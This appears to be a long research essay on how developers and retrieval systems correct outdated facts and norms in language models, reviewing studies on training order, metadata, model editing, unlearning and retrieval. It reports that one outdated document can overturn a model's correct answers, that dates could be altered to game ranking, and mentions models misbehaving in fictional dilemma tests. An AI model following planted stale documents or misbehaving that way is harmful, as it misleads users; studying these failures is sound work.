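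Developers can also change a model's values on purpose. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a second round of training on a nearly balanced set of examples removed even extreme preferences. Values in a society can take decades to change that much. But the same method could install a mistaken norm just as quickly, and the people who rely on the model would have had no part in the decision.

Replacing a model removes its values only if the new model learns its own from somewhere else. The Llama 3 models trained on WildChat moved towards GPT-3.5's habit of not taking sides, even though they were newer and came from a different company.

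## Correcting outdated views through training

Developers can try to correct outdated views by changing the training text, its order, or the parameters of a finished model. Correction is harder when the training text includes the newer view but older text outweighs it. Developers must then change the balance between old and new text or help the model distinguish them.

### Adding and removing text

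Take the 900 bean documents that give ten minutes and the 100 that give thirty. If a developer repeats each of the newer documents w times, frequency matching gives the new figure a probability of

$$\frac{100w}{900 + 100w}$$

which exceeds one half once w is above 9. Deleting more than 800 of the old documents has the same effect. That loses little if they are all copies of one cookbook, but a page with an old boiling time may also be the only source of something useful.

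Removing duplicates can also delete corrections. When a café moves, the address may be the only thing that changes on its web page, and a filter that compares new pages with old ones could discard the updated page as a copy. Partly for this reason, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) removed duplicates only within each month in *TiC-LM*, a study of how to keep models current with monthly web crawls. A filter that kept the latest version of each page would avoid the problem.

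Developers can also train a model on new documents that state the correction. Slocum and colleagues taught a model a false claim with 40,000 generated documents. The same method could presumably teach a true claim, but it would be expensive on a large scale. Teaching a model the 1,709 revised medical recommendations in ChronoEvo would take about 68 million documents, at 40,000 each.

### Marking documents with their source or date

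Another approach keeps both views in the corpus and labels the documents. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. They left the domains out for the last 10% of training so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, did as well on ten standard tests as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. Most web corpora already record the addresses, so the method takes almost no extra work.

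Users can also steer the finished model by starting a prompt with a domain. On a test of common-sense questions, the model scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% when it began with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. A user could similarly put a food agency's address before a question about beans, but the agency's old leaflet and new notice have the same domain, so a source label can't separate them. Gao and colleagues did not test outdated claims.

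*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that labeling documents with their web addresses sped up pretraining, while labeling them with quality scores or topics made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores do help if they are fine-grained enough. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels became worse at working out from a short passage what kind of text they were reading. The same problem could arise with a plain question from a user, which is also a short passage.

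In *A Model of the Language Process*, Duderstadt and Helm (2026) trained TLM-1, a model that fills in missing words, on about 750 million words of American English from 1990 to 2019. They began each text with a special token for its year but usually hid it, so the model also learned to guess the year. It guessed correctly 70% of the time. Yet when they gave it a year and asked it to complete "President ___ made a speech today", it answered "Obama" for every year.

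Bayes' rule shows how this can happen:

$$P(F \mid C, T) = \frac{P(T \mid F, C)}{P(T \mid C)} \times P(F \mid C)$$

F is the missing word, C is the rest of the sentence and T is the year. The fraction measures how strongly the year supports the word, and the last factor is the word's probability when the year is unknown. Suppose the year 1995 favours Clinton over Obama by 10 to 1, but without a year the model favours Obama by 50 to 1. With the year included, it will still favour Obama by 5 to 1. When Duderstadt and Helm replaced the last factor with equal probabilities for the four most likely names, the model's answers matched the presidents' actual terms.

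TLM-1 had therefore learned which president belonged to which year, but a general bias toward one name outweighed what it had learned. Duderstadt and Helm suspect that the bias came from an uneven corpus or from the undated model they built TLM-1 on. Adding dates to the training text was not enough to remove it. Their remedy works only if the question comes with a year and the right answer is among the candidates.

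In *TiMoE*, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained a separate small model on each two-year slice of text from 2013 to 2024. They combined the models' predictions, leaving out any model whose slice ended after the date of the question. This cut the number of answers that relied on events after that date by up to 15%. The method helps less with outdated answers, because all the models, including the oldest, are used for a question about the present.

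### Reading the web in date order

Developers normally shuffle pages from all years together. If they instead train a model on older pages first, the last updates to its parameters come from the newest text. *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training* (Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods using models with 6 billion parameters, trained on 2.5 trillion tokens of web text. One model was trained on shuffled crawls from 2020 to 2024, and the other on crawls from 2018 to 2025 in chronological order. The test had about 7,000 questions, such as who coached the Charlotte Hornets in a given year, with wrong options taken mainly from neighbouring years.

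The shuffled model did best on questions about 2015 and 2020. It did little better than guessing on questions about 2024, although its training text included crawls from that year. Versions of the ordered model saved after each year of text each did best on the year just before their text ended. The ordered model trailed the shuffled model on general tests for much of training but finished level with it.

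Some of the ordered model's lead on 2024 may come from the 2025 crawls, which weren't in the shuffled model's training data. But the version of the ordered model whose training text ended in 2024 did best on 2023, while the shuffled model peaked years earlier, so the order probably mattered too. The ordered model also forgot some older facts and was still weak on recent ones, choosing the right answer for 2024 over one wrong option about 58% of the time.

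### Chronological and shuffled biographies

The two models in that comparison were trained on different crawls as well as in a different order. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, changed only the order. They invented 25,000 people and wrote 1,000 short records about each, spread over the years 2000 to 2024. Each record gave the person's birthday, birth city, university, field of study, employer and employer's city. The birthday and birth city never changed, while the university and field typically changed three times and the employer and its city ten times.

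Some models were trained on the records in chronological order, and others on the same records shuffled. In one version of the data every record began with its year, in a second only half of them did, and in a third none did. The models had 110, 350 or 682 million parameters and went through the records five times.

On each pass through the data, the chronological models could answer questions about the period they had just been trained on but quickly lost the ability to answer questions about earlier ones. The shuffled models could answer questions about any year. In the chronological data, two consecutive records of the same person gave the same details about 99% of the time, compared with 20% after shuffling. The chronological models could therefore predict the next record well by repeating the last one, without learning what the dates meant.

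Zhao and Zhu then taught each model new facts, such as a new employer for someone it already knew. They did this by training a small set of added parameters, called a LoRA adapter, on a sentence that stated the new fact, and stopped when the new answer became more likely than the old one. The chronological models needed 27 to 58% fewer steps. These are the median numbers for replacing a known fact:

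| Parameters | No dates: chronological | No dates: shuffled | All dated: chronological | All dated: shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 110 million | 51 | 88 | 53 | 73 |
| 350 million | 50 | 116 | 55 | 90 |
| 682 million | 49 | 118 | 54 | 87.5 |

### How many steps an update takes

Zhao and Zhu explain the difference with a law that divides a distance by a speed:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{D}{\eta \, A \, \lVert g_0 \rVert_1}$$

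$\hat{N}$ is the predicted number of steps. D is the distance the update has to cover, measured as the old answer's log probability minus the new answer's. The learning rate η sets how far a parameter can move in one step. The gradient $g_0$ lists how sensitive the new answer's loss is to each parameter at the start, and $\lVert g_0 \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

Zhao and Zhu trained with Adam, which begins by moving each parameter by about η in whichever direction lowers the loss. The first step therefore covers a distance of about η times $\lVert g_0 \rVert_1$. Later steps are somewhat faster on average, so they included a constant A, which they estimated at 1.27 from part of their data.

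Suppose the old employer has a probability of 0.9 and the new one 0.001. The distance between them is log 900, or about 6.8. If the first step covers 0.1, the law predicts 6.8 / (1.27 × 0.1), or about 54 steps. With a gradient half as large, it predicts 107 steps.

The predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the number of steps the models needed. The distances were similar for the two kinds of model, but the chronological models' gradients were 1.4 to 2.8 times as large when the update replaced a known fact. The law doesn't explain why training on text in date order leaves a model with larger gradients. It also doesn't distinguish true updates from false ones, so a model that learns corrections quickly probably learns mistakes quickly too.

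### Keeping the past while learning the present

To get both advantages, Zhao and Zhu shuffled the records from before 2021, with their dates, and kept the later ones in chronological order, with half of their dates removed. Of the training orders tested, only this one produced a model that answered well about past years and also gave the latest facts when a question had no date. The model needed 16 to 44% fewer steps to update than one trained on the same records fully shuffled, and the updates damaged 5 to 57% fewer of its other facts.

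Zhao and Zhu also experimented on a model that had learned newer facts but usually failed to give them by default. The model, trained on shuffled records, answered 98% of questions correctly when they named a year, but gave the latest answer to only 25% of undated ones. They then trained it further on records it had already seen. When the recent records were in chronological order, its score on undated questions rose to 93%, and its score on dated ones stayed at 98%. When the same records were shuffled, it scored 22% on undated questions. The balance of old and new text was the same both times, so the order alone made the difference.

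A similar method was tried on Google's Gemma 2 9B with about 5,300 real facts, such as the successive coaches of Tottenham Hotspur. After a short extra stage of training, the model's accuracy on undated questions about the latest facts rose from 42% to 98%. But on changing facts left out of this training, it lost about a quarter of its originally correct answers about past years.

Li and colleagues tested how much old text needs to be mixed back in when a model trains on new text, a technique called replay. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on a web crawl from May 2013, then updated them with 113 later crawls, one at a time, up to July 2024. Without replay, the models forgot much of the older web text. When half of each month's training used older text and the learning rate fell over time, the models predicted web text about as well as models retrained from scratch every two years,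 using 2.6 times less computation.

The best amount of replay depended on the subject. The table compares each updated model with one trained on all the crawls together, using text from about the same date as the model's latest crawl. The figures are differences in the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better:

| Text used in each update | PyTorch documentation | Mathematics questions and answers |
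| --- | --- | --- |
| New text only | −0.002 | 0.030 |
| Half new, half old | 0.032 | −0.008 |
| Equal amounts from every month so far | 0.119 | −0.025 |

Li and colleagues think replay gave too much weight to pages from before 2016, when the programming library PyTorch was released. Mathematics changes slowly, and the older crawls had more useful text about it. A developer who replays old text to preserve mathematics may therefore also preserve obsolete programming advice. Choosing the replayed pages by subject could help, but perplexity doesn't show which answer a model would give to a question.

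### Editing one stored fact

Editing methods change a fact in a finished model directly. One of the best known is ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. It treats part of the network as a lookup table. When the model reads the name of a country, its early layers produce a list of numbers k, called the key. A matrix W then turns the key into another list, Wk, from which later layers can draw facts about the country. The editor finds a list v that would make the model name the new finance minister, and changes the matrix so that the key leads to v. The simplest such change is

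$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. Keys unrelated to k give the same result as before, but similar keys don't, so ROME uses a version of the update that changes the results for common keys as little as possible.

This changes one association but may leave others that depend on it outdated. Suppose the new finance minister is a former judge called Ana Costa. The edited model may name her as minister but still describe her as a judge, because a question about her job starts from her name and so uses a different key. It may also still say that her predecessor will present the next budget. A person would infer from the appointment that both statements are wrong, but a model may have learned each fact from separate text.

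An edit can also change answers that should stay the same. Zhao and Zhu made 60 edits to their biography models with ROME and three later methods. ROME changed about 80% of the models' answers about the edited person's past, and the other methods changed roughly 15 to 25%. All four changed between 1 and 4% of answers about other people, and that damage was 50 to 63% lower in the model that was trained on its recent records in order. These were tiny models with simple facts. A moral norm would be harder to edit because it applies to many subjects and has no single short answer.

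### Making a model forget a claim

Unlearning is meant to remove a claim from a model without replacing it. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tested it on 438 claims from computer science papers, medical papers and a set of retracted papers. All the papers came from Dolma, so the models had probably seen them in training. For each claim, they wrote up to eight questions in different formats and wordings and divided these into two sets. They trained a model to forget the answers to one set, then checked whether it could still answer the other, which would show that it retained the claim.

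One method, gradient difference, raises the loss on the answers to be forgotten and lowers it on answers to be kept. Another, NPO+RT, treats the unwanted answers as bad examples and also trains on answers to be kept. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers on the retracted papers, before and after training on the first set, with scores on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge:

| Model and method | Questions used in training | Other questions on the same claims | MMLU |
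| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 7B, gradient difference | 88 → 45 | 85 → 78 | 59 → 59 |
| Olmo 3 7B, NPO+RT | 88 → 63 | 85 → 75 | 59 → 55 |
| Llama 3 8B, gradient difference | 85 → 68 | 76 → 75 | 65 → 65 |
| Llama 3 8B, NPO+RT | 85 → 33 | 76 → 13 | 65 → 51 |

In the first three cases, the model mostly lost the answers to the questions it had trained on and kept the claim. Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods suppress particular wordings. In the last case, the forgetting did carry over to the other questions, but the model's general knowledge also dropped sharply. The same happened with this model and method on the medical papers.

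Even if unlearning succeeded, it would be a poor way to correct a model. A user who asks about a discredited treatment needs to hear that researchers once believed it worked and why they stopped. A model that had unlearned the claim couldn't explain this, and might repeat the claim as soon as a user mentioned it. Most of the claims in the test came from unretracted papers, so the experiment measures how well unlearning works, not whether it makes a model's answers more accurate.

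### Training on past and present norms

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym*, a set of tests for methods that would let a model's values change as society's do. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century and further trained two Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on each century's text. The 18 resulting models stand in for the people of their time. The researchers measured each model's values on 19 scales, using questions about moral dilemmas, moral principles and views of the world.

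An AI system then moves through the nine centuries, learning from the answers these models give. There are three tasks:

- **Follow:** match the values of each century as it arrives.
- **Predict:** come close to the values of later centuries, using only the evidence so far.
- **Coevolve:** influence the simulated people, who also learn from the AI's answers, so that their values end up close to those of later centuries.

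Qiu and colleagues compared retraining a model on each century's preferences with methods that extend the trend in those preferences. For example, if approval of something rose from 40% to 55% in a century, a simple trend method would train the model towards 70%. Neither approach was consistently better. With DPO, retraining on the current century's preferences scored slightly higher than the best trend method even on the prediction task (31.7 against 31.3). The researchers call their results exploratory.

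They also report that the historical models reflected past values only to a limited extent. One likely reason is that Llama 3 had already been trained on a vast amount of modern text, as had the encoder in *The Moral Choice Machine*. The texts were almost all in English, so they provide little evidence about other cultures.

A deeper problem with the scoring is that the second and third tasks reward a system for coming closer to what people believed later. A system that rejected a cruel new doctrine in favour of an older, kinder one could lose points. By treating this score as a measure of progress, Qiu and colleagues undercut their description of the approach as "value-neutral", which rests on its making no assumption about the direction of moral progress.

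Developers can try to teach a model the reasons behind norms instead of which norms came later. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

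Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was less encouraging in a December 2026 update on his team's priorities, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two findings are compatible, since some kinds of training can generalize much better than others.

Neither Kutasov and colleagues nor Lindsey tested outdated norms directly. A developer could do so by training a model to give reasoned advice about treating working parents fairly, then asking it to draft job references for applicants with young children. If training didn't change the references, the model would have learned to discuss the newer norm without following it. The test would also need cases where the older norm is better justified, to check that the model hadn't learned to prefer whatever sounds modern.

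### Who decides what counts as a correction

Giving newer text more weight lets developers decide which changes are corrections. A company could treat its own political opinions as corrections, and users would notice only that the default answer had changed.

Leaving the corpus alone still involves such choices, because developers already filter pages for quality and repeat the ones they prefer. Without further weighting, the corpus favours whatever people copied most. A better safeguard is to give extra weight only where a public record, such as an amended statute or a revised guideline, shows what changed and why. Outsiders could check the list of changes and their weights if the developer published both. Fine-tuning a model towards a particular year, as Zhao and colleagues did with Llama 2, needs the same openness about who chose the answers.

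That works for the boiling time of a bean, but moral changes have no comparable record, so the objection is much stronger for them. Training in date order means that later text overrides earlier text, though it may look impartial because nobody picks individual corrections. A model trained this way in 1930s Germany would have learned the Nazi version of the Golden Rule.

Marking documents with dates is easier to defend, since it keeps both the older and newer views without requiring the developer to judge which is right. The developer would still have to choose which year the model should assume when a question doesn't name one. The present is the obvious choice for most factual questions, but for moral questions it makes current opinion the default.

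## Correcting outdated views when the model is used

Developers can also supply the correction along with the question, without changing the model's parameters. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval for short. The system turns the user's question into search queries, ranks the matching documents, and puts the best few into the prompt before the model answers. Chat assistants that search the web work this way, and so does a hospital assistant that searches the hospital's own guidelines.

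Retrieval is the obvious remedy for an unseen correction, because the model needn't have learned it. It can also help with an outweighed one, since a prompt that includes the food agency's notice is a very different context from a bare question about beans. But web search draws on much the same pages as the training text. Suppose 900 pages about the bean give the old time of ten minutes and 100 give the new time of thirty. If a search engine picked five pages at random, the chance that all five gave the old time would be 0.9⁵, or 59%, and the chance that at least three gave the new one would be under 1%. Real search engines don't pick at random, so the actual chances depend on how they rank the pages.

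### Searching for what is already popular

The assistant first has to decide whether to search. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, asked three assistants 80 questions about what to buy in Italy. When search was available, GPT-5.5 used it 98% of the time and Gemini 3.6 Flash only 44%. A model that has learned an old answer well may never search for a newer one. A probe that detects facts likely to have changed could help it decide when to search.

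Web search did not make the assistants less likely to name popular brands. A brand that Italians looked up ten times as often on Google appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred without search and 0.89 more with it. One reason may be that the model writes its own search queries. Of the travel brands GPT-5.5 mentioned, its first query, written before it saw any web page, already named 45% of those in the most popular fifth and 7% of those in the least popular fifth.

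Brands are only an analogy for old views, and a popular brand may be popular because it is good. But a model that has learned that beans should boil for ten minutes could similarly search for "boil beans ten minutes" and find pages that give the same time. Describing the buyer, including their attitude to price, somewhat weakened the preference for popular brands, so a more specific question may help.

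Search ranking can add to the problem. *Domain-specific information retrieval*, a 2026 survey, notes that search engines may rank a page from a popular site above a more relevant page. The model can't cite a page that the search didn't return, and *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) found that most of the variation in which pages assistants cite arises during retrieval, before they write the answer.

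### Telling old versions from new ones

Even a relevant page from a good source may be out of date. If a company changes a policy from 30 days to 60, both versions match a question about it almost equally well, as *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, measured the effect with a search engine that held current and past versions of Wikipedia articles. They used 10,000 questions whose answers had changed, and checked which documents appeared among the first five results:

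| Ranking method | Found a current document | Found an outdated document |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance only | 87% | 88% |
| Relevance and date | 70% | 50% |

Taking dates into account removed many outdated documents but also some current ones, perhaps because newer pages on other subjects displaced them. Past versions of a Wikipedia article are nearly identical to the current one, which made the test unusually hard in that respect.

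Assistants that search the open web may already tend to cite newer pages. For *Navigating the Shift* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues asked for rankings of cars and consumer electronics. Three assistants cited car pages with median ages of 148 to 217 days, compared with 493 days for Google's results. However, the researchers could date only 44% of Google's car pages, and a new page can still repeat an old claim.

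A date can also sway a model when it has nothing to do with the content. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had seven older models rank 100 passages by relevance. They then added invented dates a year apart, with the latest on the lowest-ranked passage, and asked for a new ranking. Every model moved later-dated passages up. The average date of the top ten shifted by 0.8 to 4.8 years, while completely reversing the list would have shifted it by 90 years. The bias was therefore modest, but someone could use it to raise an old page's ranking by changing its date.

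Recording which statement replaced which reduces the need to guess from dates which one is current. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, describes a product that stores facts as a subject, a relation and a value, and retires the old value when a newer statement contradicts it. It correctly answered 95 to 100% of questions about changing software projects, compared with 20 to 47% for ordinary retrieval. Yadav's company sells the product. Retiring old values this way assumes that the newest statement is right, which is reasonable for a company's own records but not for the open web. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) warns that simpler methods have other faults, since sorting everything by recency can bury the relevant document, and a model told to prefer recent text may still pick the wrong value.

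### What one outdated document can do

A model that has learned the correction may abandon it if the search returns only an old document. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested this in *Stale-Document Poisoning* with 317 reversals recorded in official sources: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. One was the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, which for four decades had required courts to defer to federal agencies.

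They first tested twelve models on medical questions without giving them any documents. The models answered 88 to 100% of the questions correctly when the reversal was long settled, but only 61 to 90% when it was recent. Qwen2.5 7B got 61% of the recent ones right, GPT-4o 76% and Claude Opus 4.5 87%. The gap was statistically significant for ten of the twelve models. The recent questions may have been harder, and some of those reversals happened near or after the end of the models' training, so the gap doesn't establish whether the models never saw the corrections or saw them outweighed by older text.

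For each question that a model had answered correctly, the researchers then added one document with the old recommendation. The main version of the prompt called it the "most current" documentation and told the model, "if it conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation". These are the shares of correct answers that the document overturned:

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
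| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

GPT-5.5, which was not one of the twelve, correctly answered at least 92% of the questions in each field without documents. One outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. The effect was smaller in law (12 of 46), software (2 of 18) and platform policy (2 of 15). Ahmed and colleagues do not say which instruction GPT-5.5 received.

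A model that follows an old document when told to is partly obeying the instruction. With a neutral label and no instruction, the outdated document overturned 37% of Qwen 7B's correct medical answers and 30% of Llama 8B's. Adding only the instruction raised these figures to 75% and 66%. The lower figures are a better guide to ordinary use, at least for small models, and they are still high.

When retrieval supplied a current document, all six models tested gave the current answer to at least 86 of the 87 medical questions with the main version of the prompt, including nearly all those they had got wrong without a document. One good document can therefore correct an outdated answer, however much of the training text is outdated. But a bad document is dangerous because the models readily follow that too.

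### A defence based on dates

Ahmed and colleagues also tested a way to rank documents before the model sees them. Each question had one current and two outdated documents, and the system scored each of them:

$$\text{score} = 0.5 \times \text{similarity} + 0.5 \times \text{recency} + 0.1 \times s$$

Similarity measures how well the document matches the question. Recency runs from 0 for the oldest document in the collection to 1 for the newest, and s is 1 if the document explicitly mentions that one rule has replaced another. Suppose the food agency's old leaflet has a similarity of 0.8 and a recency of 0, while its new notice has a similarity of 0.7 and a recency of 1. Ranking by similarity alone would choose the leaflet. With this formula, the notice scores 0.85 and the leaflet 0.40, even without the bonus for s. Swapping the two dates would give the leaflet 0.90 and the notice 0.35.

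In tests of Qwen 7B and GPT-4o on medicine and law, the method reduced the share of overturned answers by 5 to 10 percentage points when the dates were correct. GPT-4o's share fell from 70% to 61% in law and from 62% to 53% in medicine, so most of the problem remained. The results improved little without dates, and the system never chose the current document when the dates were wrong.

### When the prompt contradicts what the model has learned

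A model could read a correction and still answer from what it learned in training, but this seems less common than following a bad document. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave 27 models questions on common sense and school mathematics, along with claims from a user or a document. When a model's own answer was wrong, it accepted a correct claim 78 to 90% of the time on average. When its own answer was right, it resisted a wrong claim only 31 to 41% of the time. None of the questions concerned outdated views, and a model can accept a correction without fully applying it, as the gap in ChronoEvo showed.

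Models may rely more on memory when the subject is familiar. In a second experiment for *Navigating the Shift*, Chen and colleagues swapped the names of two items throughout the text that GPT-4o had retrieved. Its rankings of popular items moved by 2.6 places on average, and those of niche items by 4.6. However, shuffling the retrieved passages moved them by 2.3 and 4.2 places, so the difference between popular and niche items may mostly reflect how unstable the rankings were.

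Frequency can also matter within the prompt. In *Whose Facts Win?*, 13 models preferred a claim from a government body to one from a social media user. When the prompt showed the same user's claim twice, all of them switched to favouring the user's claim. They mostly kept their original preference when the claim appeared once, attributed to two users. Repeated text therefore swayed them more than additional sources did. If a search returns four copies of the old cookbook and one agency notice, the repetition could lead a model to favour the cookbook's advice, which already dominated the training text. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their preference for the government source. Removing copies before they reach the prompt is simpler, though reworded versions of the same claim would remain.

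Another approach is to make the model look for conflicts between a document and what it already knows. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash documents with deliberate errors. It answered 63.0% of the questions correctly with an ordinary prompt, and 73.5% when told to override documents that contradicted established facts. Accuracy reached 78.1% when the model had to state the document's answer and its own, compare them, identify the claim they disagreed about, and decide between them. But neither of these added instructions clearly helped when the error was a wrong date. Telling a model to trust established facts could also lead it to reject a genuine correction, because what it treats as established may be the old view.

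The confidence a model expresses is a poor guide to which side has the better evidence. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, science questions along with stronger or weaker evidence for the right answer. For example, the evidence might come from a reputable source or an anonymous post, or report recent or older findings. Stronger evidence raised the models' stated confidence, but not the probability they gave to their answers, and it didn't always make them more accurate. Adding sentences that contradicted the evidence barely changed the models' confidence. Both models are now old, so newer ones may do better.

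### Stating today's date

The simplest measure is to put today's date in the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues did this, gave the date of each passage, and told the models to prioritize the newest information. With one current passage and two irrelevant ones, Llama 3.1 70B answered 93% of questions correctly and 4% wrongly, and declined the rest. Replacing one irrelevant passage with an outdated one lowered correct answers to 81% and raised wrong answers to 14%. The same change lowered Qwen2.5 7B's correct answers from 77% to 54%.

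The order of the passages greatly affected accuracy. Putting the newest first raised Llama 70B's to 88% but lowered Qwen 7B's to 41%, so no single order suits every model. Order may matter even more when an assistant finds and opens documents itself. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that the first evidence then influences the final answer more than it does when the assistant receives all the documents at once.

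Ahmed and colleagues tested dates more directly with 50 of their reversals. They showed models the same old document twice and changed only the date of the question, so that the document was valid the first time and superseded the second. A model should give the old answer the first time and the new one the second. Changing the date alone added few such switches, a net 6 of 50 for Qwen 72B and 7 of 50 for Llama 70B. When the prompt also stated when the old recommendation had stopped applying, Qwen 72B switched in all 50 cases and Llama 70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters improved much less.

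An expiry date such as "replaced in March 2024" is more useful to a model than a publication date such as "published in 2010", because the model doesn't have to work out whether the advice still holds. Courts, medical societies and software maintainers could publish expiry dates in a form that search systems can read. When a model answers from memory, naming a year has had mixed results. It helped Llama 2 with facts about the past, but naming a recent year did not bring out newer attitudes in survey questions.

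### Asking what changed

A user can also ask how a view has changed, with a question such as "How has the advice on boiling this bean changed, and why?" Plain recipes rarely discuss this, so under frequency matching the answer should draw mostly on documents that mention both boiling times and the tests that led to the change. The question could therefore bring out an outweighed correction even if the user doesn't know the year. Used as a search query, it is also more likely to find the page that announced the new advice.

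Asking a model whether advice has changed can't elicit a correction that is missing from both its training text and its search results. A leading question might also cause the model to invent a change. Models can be poor at recalling how advice developed. In tests by Guan and colleagues, GPT-5 rarely identified the years in which each medical recommendation applied. It is safer to have the assistant find dated documents and build the history from those.

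### Showing the disagreement

When documents conflict, an assistant can show the conflict instead of giving one answer. For each answer, it could list the original sources and their dates, counting copies of the same text once, and say which answer is in force. This would reveal a disagreement that greedy decoding hides and that users may not look for themselves. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) reviews research showing that direct answers in search results make people more satisfied but less likely to explore the other results.

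Presenting conflicting answers as equals would be a mistake when the fact is settled. Someone about to cook a toxic bean needs to be told "thirty minutes", and then why many recipes still say ten. If the model lists both times neutrally, the user could choose ten minutes and become ill. Showing the disagreement is more useful when the evidence is divided, or when the right answer depends on something the user hasn't mentioned, such as which country's law applies.

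Finding the right document doesn't settle a moral question. Suppose a parent asks whether it is wrong to smack a child, in a country that banned smacking two years ago. Retrieval can find the ban, a recent opinion poll and studies of how smacking affects children. These can correct an assistant that still describes smacking as legal or overestimates how many people approve of it, and the studies may also undermine some arguments for smacking.

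The methods that work best for facts can mislead when applied to norms. Ranking sources by date works for the old law, which stopped applying on a particular day, but it would also push down a 1985 argument about parents' rights that is as good or as bad as it was then. Ranking by authority has a similar problem. *Whose Facts Win?* cautions that individuals from marginalized groups can be more credible than institutions. In 1820, a preference for official sources would have put laws that protected slavery ahead of enslaved people's own accounts.

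A report of the norm's history and the reasons on each side is less exposed to these problems, but the search has to find that material. A single query about smacking may return ten popular pages that all take the same side. An assistant could instead search separately for the main positions and for the experiences of those affected, including people whose parents smacked them. The number of pages on each side would then have less effect on how much space each side gets in the report.

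None of this helps much when the assistant has to act on a norm without discussing it. An employer who wants fair job references can put a rule in the prompt, such as "Do not mention whether an applicant has children." The assistant then doesn't have to infer a norm from its training text, and the employer can change the rule without retraining the model. The employer's rule may itself be outdated, however.
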